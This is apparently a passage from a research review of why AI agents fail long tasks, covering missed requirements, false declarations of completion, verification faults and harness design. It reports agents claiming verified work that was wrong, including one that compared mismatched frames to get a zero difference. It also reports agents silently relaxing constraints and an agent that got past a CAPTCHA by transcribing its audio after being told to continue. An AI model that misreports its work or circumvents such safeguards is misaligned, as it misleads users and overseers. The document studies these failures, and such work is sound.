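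The second conclusion is right in a weak sense. In one study of web agents, success fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interactions. The agents often lost track of the objective or repeated actions that weren't working. But Albayaydh and colleagues go further, arguing that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than it would under a constant hazard. They cite METR's finding that agents completed nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take over four hours. A constant hazard with a half-life of one hour would give almost the same results, with about 95% success at four minutes and 6% at four hours.

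The review is also a limited test of Rahman and colleagues' findings. It is narrative rather than systematic, and several of its most striking results come from GPT-4 and other old models. It doesn't count first mistakes or diffuse failures, so we can't tell from it whether 43% of failures in travel planning, for example, would also lack a decisive mistake. It does find that agents have improved most on short, well-specified tasks, such as choosing the right tool for a single request, and less on tasks where many requirements must be met at once.

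## Missed requirements and parts that do not fit together

An agent's steps can each be correct and still produce a wrong result for several reasons. The agent may never learn a requirement, or may learn it and later drop it. It may split the task so that no part covers a certain requirement, or build two parts on conflicting assumptions.

### Requirements the agent never learns

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an incomplete request hurts an agent's performance. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that had each paid at least $4,000 in total. In each task, a client wants new software but leaves important details out of the request. The tasks have 512 requirements, or about five each, and every requirement has its own tests. An agent completes a task only if its software passes all of that task's tests.

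The researchers tested the two cheapest of their nine models with three different amounts of information. In the first condition, the agent had only the incomplete request and some project files. In the second, it could question a simulated client before writing any code. The client was another language model that knew the full requirements but answered only what the agent asked. In the third, the agent had the full requirements from the start.

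| Model | Information | Requirements met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Incomplete request | 37.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Request and questions | 82.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Full requirements | 93.2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Incomplete request | 36.0% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Request and questions | 77.8% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Full requirements | 91.1% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking questions therefore closed

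(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) ≈ 62.3%

of the gap between the incomplete request and the full requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed 51.5%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from questions the agents didn't ask. They could ask as many as they liked, but when they chose to stop, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. (These averages exclude conversations with an unusually high or low number of questions.) Agents can sometimes work out the rest from the project files or a partial answer, which would explain how GPT-5.6 Luna still met most requirements.

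Full requirements helped much more here than in SWE-CoWork, where they didn't raise completion at all. This may be because each task here has only about five requirements.

Agents can also fail to ask for information that another agent holds. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. Each agent in a team had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. In one legal scenario, the lead agent had to draft a fee letter, and it reported that a related commitment letter was not available for review. Another agent had the commitment letter, but the lead never contacted that agent.

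The lead could have looked up its teammates in a directory, but across the study, whether a lead contacted other agents depended mainly on whether the task's wording named the documents those agents held. The fee letter still scored 0.74 out of 1, so the user could not have learned from a partial score that an important source was missing.

### Requirements lost after the agent learns them

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents understood what they had learned. When an agent finished asking questions, the researchers started two separate runs from the same context. The agent built the software in one run and answered a question about each requirement in the other, so these test questions couldn't give the builder hints.

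Agents rarely misunderstood a requirement that the client had fully explained. Depending on the model, they answered 3–6% of the questions about such requirements incorrectly and another 2–15% only partly. They also had trouble turning requirements into code. GPT-6 Astra, which completed the most tasks (67%), failed the tests for about 11% of all requirements. In about two thirds of those failures, it had answered the matching question correctly. For GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the share was about one third. This suggests that as models get better at finding out what a client wants, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from implementation.

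In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if its historical data had the wrong format, but return an empty result if the data was valid and empty. But the code it wrote first converted any input into a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty one, so the program returned an empty result instead of reporting an error.

The comparison probably overstates how well agents kept track of the requirements, because a question about a requirement serves as a reminder of it, and the model had no such reminder while writing code.

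When the same two models could ask the client more questions while coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Their answers about the requirements also became less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused the current requirements with earlier assumptions they had since replaced. Stronger models might handle later questions better. They may need to in real projects, because about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request in the original Upwork conversations emerged after the first quarter of the recorded period.

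Requirements can also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found cases where the delegated task omitted or changed a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or a required approval. In a scenario about customer records, a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist about a proposed discount. The specialist approved it on conditions that included price protection for at most 12 months and a renewal cap of 7%. The specialist had done its part correctly, but the coordinator never passed the decision to the agent in charge of the customer record, so the final record didn't apply those terms.

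### Conditions that no part covers

Some requirements concern several parts of a task, and splitting the task can leave no agent responsible for them. Suppose one agent handles invoices 1–20 and another handles 21–40, and a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, once in each batch. Each agent can process its batch without error, but neither can see both copies, so the firm might pay the supplier twice.

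The same problem can arise inside a single agent's work. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies and examined the failures in about 130 sets of results. Some tasks concerned clinical trials, whose rules can require a stronger response each time an event recurs. For example, staff might have to document the first occurrence, change the dose after the second and withdraw the participant after the third. Agents handled the individual events correctly but treated each visit separately and never triggered the stronger responses.

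Agents made a similar mistake when choosing job candidates. One task was to pick six of 24 applicants, which requires comparing them with one another, but the agents assessed each CV on its own. They sometimes prioritized technical depth for one applicant and breadth of experience for the next, so the shortlist was inconsistent even though each assessment could be reasonable.

In purchasing tasks, agents separately optimised features that affect one another, such as price, power use and heat. Suppose circuit board A costs $100 and needs $40 of cooling, while board B costs $110 and needs $10 of cooling. An agent that picks the cheapest board and then the cheapest adequate cooling will pay $140, although the best combination costs $120. In the tasks Lu and colleagues examined, separate optimisation raised costs to an average of 26% above the best joint solution.

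Sometimes no solution meets all the constraints at once, even though each can be met on its own. In such cases, most agent responses offered a "best effort" solution instead of reporting that the task was impossible. To produce one, an agent could relax a constraint without saying so. A buyer who acted on such a solution might order equipment that doesn't meet the specification.

These findings come from a qualitative analysis of early-2026 models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They show how parts can fail to combine, but not how often current agents make these mistakes.

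### Parts built on conflicting assumptions

Agents can also cover every part of a task but base the parts on different facts or definitions. In investment reports, Lu and colleagues found contradictory estimates of the same market, such as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the later analysis. Some reports also gave a company's obtainable market as larger than the market it could serve, which is impossible because the obtainable market is part of the market it can serve. Each paragraph looked plausible alone, so someone who read only the summary or only the analysis might rely on a figure that the other section contradicted.

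When the parts are files for different programs, a conflict can stop the work completely. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 engineering tasks. In 24 of them, the agent had to carry a design through several programs, for example by drawing a part in one and simulating it in another. Only 6 of the 168 runs on these tasks succeeded. With the same model and the same kind of interface, agents that had to coordinate several programs kept only 11% of their score on tasks in just one of those programs. They kept 68% when they had to work from a drawing, so the size of the drop depended on the kind of difficulty added.

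In one failed run, importing a drawing into the next program changed its scale. The agent corrected the units, but after a crash it imported the drawing again and the error returned. It was still trying to prepare the distorted part for simulation when it reached its limit of 300 turns. In another run, the agent produced all 18 required files and declared the task complete. But it had used the wrong column name for the diameter of a mounting hole, so the benchmark's checker couldn't read the value.

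Gao and colleagues examined four failures closely, including these two. The other two happened inside a single program. Across the multi-program tasks, 57% of runs reached the turn limit, and many of those agents may never have had all the parts to fit together.

Gao and colleagues compared four pairs of tasks with the same engineering goals. One task in each pair required the agent to use four programs in a set order and pass specified files between them. The other let the agent use any software and asked only for the finished design. All 28 runs on the prescribed version failed, while 13 of the 28 runs on the free version succeeded. Since the models could often produce the design itself, Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs were the main obstacle.

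That is plausible, but the two versions differ in more than their handoffs. The prescribed version required 18 files, including reports, a rendered image and a log of the programs used, while the free version required one. In one prescribed run, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a 478-byte log, below the 500-byte minimum, so the run failed before the checker examined the design. A stricter test would keep the prescribed programs and handoffs but grade only the finished design. If most runs still failed, the extra files couldn't be the explanation.

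The harness may also have made handoffs harder. It showed the agent only the latest 15 turns, while runs on the multi-program tasks averaged 191 turns. If an agent chose a unit or a file name early and didn't write it down, it would no longer see that choice when a later program needed it. A separate experiment found that a longer history didn't reliably help, but it tested only lengths of 5, 10 and 15 turns.

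Agents working for different people have the additional problem that none of them can see all the evidence. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, lead agents often submitted the final work before the agents they had contacted replied, and this became more common as teams grew. Agents could also submit conflicting records of the same event. In one security scenario, the agent leading the response concealed the origin of an incident, as its private instructions required. A second agent investigated the evidence and noticed the conflict, but the two agents still submitted separate accounts that gave different causes.

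Agents sometimes prevented such conflicts. In one successful contract negotiation, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the exact terms it intended to submit and asked it to point out any differences. The two then filed matching records. But the researchers found no run in which an agent returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Comparing two records can reveal a disagreement between them, but not a false claim that both repeat.

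The study shows which failures can occur but doesn't show how common they are. The researchers found them partly through automated tagging, and they can't fully separate the effect of a model from that of its harness.

### Checking the whole and repairing the defect

Splitting a long task is often useful despite these risks, because it gives the agent a smaller goal at each stage. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe a harness that splits the task and then checks the assembled result. It works in four stages:

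1. The model divides the request into at most six subtasks and does them in order. Each subtask passes its answer and files to the next, but not its full history.
2. The model combines the answers and files into a proposed final product.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, compares the product with the original request.
4. If the verifier finds a defect, the model uses its description to repair that part, without redoing the whole task. The verifier then checks the product again.

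In one task, a user wanted changes to a slide deck about the meanings of flowers. The first subtask collected the text and an image, but the second failed with a file error and produced no deck. The verifier reported the missing deck. The repair stage then created the deck from the material already collected, and a second check confirmed that it included the requested changes.

Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on 104 everyday tasks with the model GLM-5.2, then removed the splitting, the check and repair, or both. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

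| Version | Average score | Perfect scores | Zero scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 52 | 9 | 27.6 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 54 | 3 | 38.1 minutes |
| Check and repair only | 0.804 | 51 | 2 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 5 | 53.6 minutes |

The check alone gave the same average score as splitting but added only about two minutes per task instead of ten. Using both gave the best result but took nearly twice the original time. However, the version with only the check beat the full harness on 17 tasks, and the version with neither feature beat it on 12.

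The benefit of the check is less certain than the averages suggest. With the check alone, the number of zero scores fell from nine to two, but the number of perfect scores didn't rise. The harness attempted a repair in only 3.9% of tasks, or about four. Four repairs can't account for seven fewer zero scores, so some of the improvement probably came from chance differences between runs.

Passing the check also didn't mean that the work was complete. In the full version, 95 of the 104 products passed the first time. The harness tried to repair the other nine and succeeded with six, so 101 passed in the end. Only 58 received a perfect score from the benchmark, so at least 43 products passed the harness's check but lost points in the benchmark's grading. Some of the benchmark's grades may be wrong, since it also uses a language model as a judge. The benchmark also scores some requirements that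 the request only implies, which a verifier can easily miss.

A whole-task check can find a missing memo by comparing the files with the request, and two conflicting market estimates by comparing the sections of a report. It can't detect a missed requirement that appears in neither the request nor anything else available to the verifier. If a verifier had only the incomplete request in SWE-Clar, it could approve software that lacked much of what the client wanted. It could also approve a spreadsheet that didn't flag old unpaid invoices, because the bookkeeper's request didn't mention flagging them.

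Requirements learned during the run can be missed in the same way. Zheng and colleagues give their verifier the original request, the subtask answers and the attached files. If a user adds a condition in conversation and no one records it in any of these, the final check can't test for it. A harness could reduce this risk by keeping a list of requirements, updating it after every user answer and checking the finished product against the whole list. Li and colleagues similarly recommend turning clarified requirements into concrete checks. One such check, using an invalid empty input, would have exposed GPT-5.6 Luna's error in handling historical data.

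Such a list would still omit any requirement the user never mentioned and the agent never asked about. To find those, the agent has to ask better questions, or the user has to notice what is missing from the result.

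## Why agents stop before the work is done

An agent that knows every requirement still has to decide when it has met them. In the basic agent loop, any message without a tool call ends the run, whether the agent writes "The reconciliation is complete" or "Next I'll write the memo".

The agent therefore stops when it judges that it has finished. It usually can't see the acceptance criterion, the condition by which someone will judge the finished work. Benchmarks generally hide their tests so that agents can't write code that satisfies only the tests. In ordinary work there may be no written criterion, because the bookkeeper will just open the files and see whether they are usable. To check its work, the agent must first invent a test, and if it has misunderstood the task, the test can be wrong in the same way as the work.

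### How a self-check fails

The invoice agent might report success as soon as it has saved the spreadsheet, without running any check. It might run a check that is too shallow, such as confirming that the file exists and has 40 rows. It might misread a result, for example by taking a matching total as proof that every row is right, although two errors could cancel out. Or it might find a real discrepancy of $310 and attribute it to a bank fee without looking for the fee.

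These faults probably need different fixes. A reminder may be enough for an agent that didn't check, but it won't help one that has the right evidence and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, then read all 45 runs in which the model Kimi K3 failed a task from Terminal-Bench 4 in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent finished with a final report in 35 of these runs, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. Kimi K3 passed the other 18 tasks, and if those runs ended with similar reports, about two thirds of the reports (35 of 53) were wrong.

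In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on a defect in its test program, a problem it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. Each time, the grader failed the work for the discrepancy the agent had dismissed.

In one task on this benchmark, the agent must design a chip for an 8-bit games console. The chip's simulated video output must match a reference frame pixel for pixel, but the agent receives only a test program for the console, so Kimi K3 compared the chip's picture with one from its own model of the console. Real repairs cut the mismatch more than 100-fold, but a small difference remained. The agent then kept the chip's output at frame 40 and advanced its model to frame 60. The difference fell to zero, which the agent took as proof that the picture was exact.

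When the agent said it had finished, openJiuwen prompted it to recheck every requirement. The agent spent seven more turns rechecking with the same comparison and again reported an exact match. But the grader found that 123 of 61,440 pixels (0.2%) were wrong.

With another harness, the same model also had to invent its own test and also reached a difference of zero, but it did so by removing the remaining defect, and it passed every test. The hidden criterion therefore made the first failure possible but not inevitable.

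Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen sent its recheck prompt in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks on this benchmark. The prompt led to extra testing but didn't determine the outcome in any of the matched runs they compared. They compared few runs, so the prompt may sometimes help. Still, a second check that uses the same faulty comparison as the first will usually give the same wrong answer.

### Counting verification faults

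Many studies of these faults use categories from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by reading more than 150 runs of five multi-agent systems. Three annotators then revised the definitions until their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.24 to 0.88.

The verification category in the MAST taxonomy contains three of its 14 failure modes: premature termination, no or incomplete verification, and incorrect verification. Another mode, "unaware of termination conditions", covers agents that don't recognise when to stop. The verification category made up about 21% of the failures in the original study, which used models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

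Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems, with 100 runs from Gemini 3 Flash and 105 each from Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Across all three models, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. It was 52% more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. That model often found the right signals but ended the run before confirming what they meant. Kimi K2 sometimes quit just before it solved the problem and sometimes looped indefinitely.

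Part of this association may come from how annotators assign the label. They have less reason to call a careless check incorrect when the agent's diagnosis happens to be right. The article first describes incorrect verification as fatal, but its closing list puts it among the faults that agents can recover from. Both descriptions can be partly right, because a poor check does no harm when the work is already correct.

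Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, counted differently. They ran several models twice on each task in Terminal-Bench 2 and had GPT-5.4 choose the single fault most responsible for each failed run. For the four strongest models, verification was the largest class of fault, at 47–60% of failures. Two of these models had very different profiles:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
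|---|---|---|
| Weak verification | 36% | 10% |
| No or incorrect verification | 20% | 47% |
| Both together | 56% | 57% |

The Claude model usually ran a check that was too shallow to expose the fault. Hua and colleagues say that the GPT model tended to skip the check altogether. That may be right, but their category combines missing checks with incorrect ones, so some of the 47% could be checks that the agent ran and misread. MAST instead groups missing checks with incomplete ones, so the percentages from the two schemes can't be compared directly.

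The verification class also includes premature termination. Since the class never exceeds 60%, premature termination accounts for at most 4% of the Claude model's failures and 3% of the GPT model's. According to these labels, agents failed because they wrongly judged the work to be finished, and rarely just because they quit early.

These shares are based on one model's judgement of why runs failed, and on fairly few runs. Each model had 178 runs, two for each of 89 tasks, and only some of them failed.

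### Why stronger models more often declare false success

A weaker agent may use up its steps before it has to judge whether it has finished. Verification faults were the main cause of only 27% of failures in the smaller model that Hua and colleagues trained. Execution faults caused 44%, and more than half of those came from repeating the same step.

Gao and colleagues found a similar difference on the engineering benchmark EngiWorld when they recorded how each failed run ended. The two highest-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, failed mainly by declaring their work complete when it was still wrong. Four of the other five models most often failed by running out of turns.

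| Model | Benchmark score | Failed runs analysed | Failures ending in declared completion | Estimated share of declarations that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 167 | 124 (74%) | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 186 | 162 (87%) | 57% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 224 | 87 (39%) | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 224 | 90 (40%) | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 221 | 55 (25%) | 39% |
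| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 230 | 126 (55%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 254 | 68 (27%) | 57% |

The last column is an estimate from the published counts. It assumes that every run outside the analysed failures earned some credit and ended with a declaration of completion. Under that assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol made 162 false declarations and 120 true ones, so about 57% were false.

By this estimate, the two strongest models were no worse than the others at judging their own work. They ran out of turns less often, so they more often got far enough to judge it. As agents get faster and more capable, false declarations can therefore become a larger share of their failures even if their self-checks don't get worse.

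In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol designed a mount for a thermal camera and declared it complete, but one hole still contained 3.7 cubic millimetres of material, when the task's limit was 0.1. In another run, Gemini 3.7 Flash cut a channel from the wrong face of a lid.

A picture of the part might reveal the second error, but it's a poor check for the first because, as Gao and colleagues note, a rendered view can't confirm that depths and angles are exact. On command-line tasks without a reference drawing, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a tool for viewing images lowered its score from 48.1 to 41.5, although the same tool helped Gemini 3.7 Flash. Images can also lead an agent to revise something that was already right.

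### Runs that end during planning or research

Some agents stop without judging the work finished. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness and grouped them by cause. In five, the agent planned the tool call it needed but never made it, so the run ended with nothing created. In four others, the agent kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the required file. In another eight, the agent transferred a customer to a human and treated the transfer as the end of the job, although it still had closing actions to perform.

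These counts show that the same missing file can need different remedies, but not how common each behaviour is, because the researchers searched adaptively for failures. An agent that researches for too long may need a deadline for its first draft. An agent that announces a tool call without making it may need a harness that doesn't treat the announcement as the end of the run. In one set of 961 failures, a simpler scheme labelled 264 "incomplete", while grouping the failures by cause spread those 264 across 163 groups.

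Huang and colleagues also tested their explanations by building new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the subject or the file format, then running the same agent on them. Among the 94 explanations with at least three such tasks, the same error never recurred for 48, and it recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for only 20. An explanation based on one failed run may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent usually behaves. The same caution applies to studies that assign a main cause to each run without testing it.

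Sometimes the harness ends the run. Li and colleagues found that the harness OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failed action, and only one of those runs scored above zero. Another harness, PI, ends a run when the model reaches its output limit in the middle of a turn. In the same situation, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Some of those runs might have earned partial credit anyway, but a harness that stops at this point risks losing useful work.

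### Why another study finds few verification faults

These findings seem to conflict with those of Rahman and colleagues, whose four largest families of mistakes don't include verification. The smallest of those four accounts for only 6.9% of all mistakes, so verification mistakes can make up at most that share.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Qi and colleagues, for example, found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Suppose that 25 of those runs failed mainly because of a single verification error, in which the agent wrongly judged that the work was finished. Assigning one cause to each run would attribute 50% of failures to verification, while counting every error would attribute 25 of 381 errors to it, or 6.6%.

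Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake widens the gap between correct steps and completed work, because it excludes passive observation of the environment and can miss omissions. If an agent looks at only the first rows of its spreadsheet and misses an error further down, or never checks the file at all, annotators may have no mistake to mark. More than 80% of the study's failed runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct, so the annotators can't often have counted the decision to stop as a mistake.

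The models' ages may matter too. Rahman and colleagues' software and terminal runs used models released in 2025, whereas Hua and colleagues tested newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If newer models make fewer mistakes while doing the work, the final judgement will cause a larger share of their failures. The EngiWorld results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the tasks and labels also differ. A direct test would be to assign one main cause to each of Rahman and colleagues' failed runs, then do the same for newer models' failed runs on the same tasks.

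### Lists, notes and fresh starts

Some remedies give the agent a better record of the remaining work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too long for one context window. Each new session starts with no memory of the last, which the post compares to engineers working in shifts without knowing what happened on the previous one. A summary of the post, under the same title, describes two ways this leads agents to declare work complete too early. A later session may see existing progress and declare the whole project finished, or an agent may mark a feature as complete without testing it from end to end.

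AI Engineer (2026) describes the remedy in Anthropic's post. Before coding starts, an initial agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. The harness also keeps a progress file and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. A new session can then read which features remain instead of guessing from the existing code.

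In the invoice task, an unchecked item for the memo would make its omission much easier to notice. But the list helps only if its entries are complete and its "done" marks are accurate. If the agent marks "late-payment flags" as done because the spreadsheet has a column with that name, the list will preserve the error. Claude Opus 5.5's false "done" marks in SWE-CoWork show that this risk is real. The evidence for the feature list also comes from a report of engineering practice, not a controlled experiment, so it gives no estimate of how many early stops such a list prevents.

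A model may start wrapping up its work as it approaches what it believes is its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" in an account of building whole applications with Claude. Summarising the history wasn't enough to fix it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to clear the context and give a fresh agent written notes on the current state and the next steps.

This remedy soon became unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone in Claude Opus 4.5 and calls the resets "dead weight". A harness can therefore keep wasting time and money correcting a fault that newer models no longer have.

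### A separate agent to check the work

Anthropic's harness for building applications also uses separate agents to write the software and to judge it. At first, the two agents worked on one feature at a time, and agreed in writing what "done" would mean for each feature before any coding on it began. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The judging agent then used the running application as a person would, and sent the work back if any grade fell below a set threshold.

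The agents can partly solve the problem of the hidden criterion by agreeing on a test before either can adjust it to fit the result. In the games-console task, agreeing to compare the same frame from both sources would have made the later change easier to spot. But both agents could still misunderstand the user and agree on the wrong test.

A separate evaluator agent can still be too lenient. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. Anthropic's engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times, but found this far easier than making the agent that did the work critical of its own output.

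The main comparison was between two attempts to build a program for making video games. An agent working alone produced an application in which the characters didn't respond to input. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play, with some minor flaws. One pair of builds can't show how often the harness would do better. The harness also included a planning agent that expanded the request, so the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement.

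With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator still helped with parts at the edge of the model's ability, but it was unnecessary overhead for work the model already did reliably.

### Control of stopping outside the model

A harness can also control when an agent stops, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish, and using a program to enforce stopping conditions and detect loops.

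Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, tested a system in which a program controls the whole investigation. Jha and Arora also worked on the IBM study, and the tasks come from the same benchmark, ITBench. The agent must find which component of a computer system caused a fault. The program starts with a list of the components that raised alerts, then repeats the following steps:

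1. It takes a component from the list and collects evidence about it, such as logs and measurements.
2. The model judges whether the component is healthy, is a symptom of a fault elsewhere or is the origin of the fault. It can also name other components to examine.
3. The program adds those components to the list. If the model has changed its verdict on a component, the program also puts that component's neighbours back on the list.

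The program stops when the list is empty or its budget runs out. This resembles a loop that runs while some invoice still has no row. If the list empties first, every component that was on it has a verdict, but a component that was never added may not have one.

The researchers ran 35 scenarios three times each. They compared this system with an ordinary agent and with an agent that had the same procedure in its prompt but had to carry it out itself. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each version identified the true causes in at least two of its three runs.

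| Model | Ordinary agent | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure run by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 0.0 | 94.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 88.6 |

These are large improvements, especially for the two models that did poorly alone. A stricter score, which also penalises naming the wrong component, rose from 8.6 to 86.1 for GPT-5.1. The middle column shows that telling a model to follow a procedure can produce very different results from enforcing it. Jha and colleagues think the models could not handle keeping track of the search and reasoning about causes at the same time.

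But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stopping. The program also decided which component to examine next and what evidence the model received, and the ordinary agents often failed because they never examined the faulty component. GPT-5.1 processed more than twice as much input under the program's control, so some of its gain may come from a longer search. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash processed about a third less and still improved. A test of stopping alone would let the model direct its own search but have a program decide when it may finish.

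Forcing an agent to continue can also do harm. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. Li and colleagues found that in three harnesses, the agent stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run there, and the benchmark gave no credit. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the agent twice to continue with the original task. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task for full credit. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses let agents report that a step needs a person, and that harnesses accept such a report instead of treating it as unfinished work.

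## Turning finished work into a usable, supported deliverable

An agent may be right that the work is done and still have nothing to hand over. Its results may exist only in its context, as text it has read or written, or in a system it has changed, such as the ledger. It still has to write them into the file or answer the user asked for. In the invoice task, the agent may have found both unpaid invoices and recorded them correctly in the ledger, but the owner won't know which suppliers to call unless the agent names them in the memo.

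Deliverable grounding covers this last stage and has two requirements. The output must be in the right place, open properly and contain the required parts. A reader must also be able to trace each important claim back to something the agent observed or did. For example, "Supplier A has not been paid" should trace to a particular invoice and to a search of the bank statement that found no matching payment.

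A deliverable needs to be both usable and supported, and an agent can achieve one without the other. If it never writes the memo, the evidence it collected doesn't help the owner. It may also write a tidy memo claiming that a supplier has agreed to wait for payment when no record shows such an agreement.

When the deliverable is a changed system, the change has to reach the right place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a new branch (a separate line of changes) in the main project, while the user's request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project.

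### Right state, wrong answer

APIFlow-Bench, the benchmark of chained web-service tasks, scores the work and its delivery separately. Wan and colleagues first check the state of the simulated system after the run, then check an "answer card" on which the agent gives its final answer field by field. The grader ignores differences in formatting, so 48,210 and 48210 both pass. But it fails a run that buries the number in a paragraph or omits a required reference number.

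On the clean 20-subtask chains, 219 of 855 runs failed. In 169 of those (77%), every state check passed and only the answer was wrong or incomplete. The agents in these 169 runs made a median of 16 tool calls, compared with 14 in successful runs, so they hadn't stopped early. Wan and colleagues don't report how many of the 169 gave a wrong value, left out a field or never submitted a card.

The 77% figure is much less general than it looks, because 167 of the 169 cases come from two of the nine simulated worlds. The published pass rates imply the following breakdown:

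| Worlds | Runs | Failed runs | Failed only on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| Second world | 95 | 78 | 77 |
| Other seven | 665 | 50 | 2 |

In the other seven worlds, only about 4% of failures came from the final answer alone, and models passed about 92% of runs, nearly the same as their 92.9% on single subtasks across the whole benchmark. So most of the drop to 74.4% on long chains comes from the final answer in two worlds.

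Wan and colleagues don't explain what made those answers so hard. The instructions may not have made clear what the card had to contain. The researchers looked for requirements missing from the instructions only where no model had passed, so they didn't check these two worlds, where a few runs did pass. Those passes show that a correct answer was possible, but the instructions could still have been unclear.

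Delivery is also a fairly small problem in a much broader sample. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,028 failed runs by three leading models of early 2026 on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The main failures were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests, and deliverables were only occasionally missing. A model did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.51). Still, on hard tasks, most failing agents probably had no correct result to deliver.

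### Tracing a value to the right response

APIFlow-Bench's state check also tests the second half of grounding. An agent could report the right number without doing the work, by guessing it or finding it somewhere it shouldn't have looked. To detect this, Wan and colleagues plant a unique value in the response the agent is supposed to obtain.

In the task with the expired access token, the value is the current reading. The simulated service returns it only if the agent renews the token and uses the current web address. An outdated address returns different numbers, and a summary page returns a rounded one. The grader then checks two things:

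1. The planted value appears in the agent's final workspace.
2. The record of how data moved during the run links that value to the correct response.

An agent that used the outdated address fails the first check, and one that guessed the exact number fails the second. Knowing the answer isn't enough to pass, so the researchers could publish all the expected answers, though a future model could still train on the published solutions. The check is also incomplete because 28 of the 241 single subtasks have no task-specific state requirements.

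A reviewer who tried to trick the finished grader found six faults. One task was supposed to make the agent read every page of a list, but a summary page also gave the total. In another, the agent could skip the whole chain by guessing one web address. A third fault made the grader reject correct amounts because it required a currency unit that the agent had no way of knowing. Wan and colleagues fixed all six before producing their reported results, but the reviewer made only one pass, so other faults may remain.

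This technique works because the researchers control the service. A bookkeeper can't plant a unique number in a supplier's invoice. In ordinary work, the closest equivalent is for the harness to save every tool result and the agent to record which result each figure came from. A checker can then look up each figure, although a match doesn't prove the agent used that source.

### Missing and empty files

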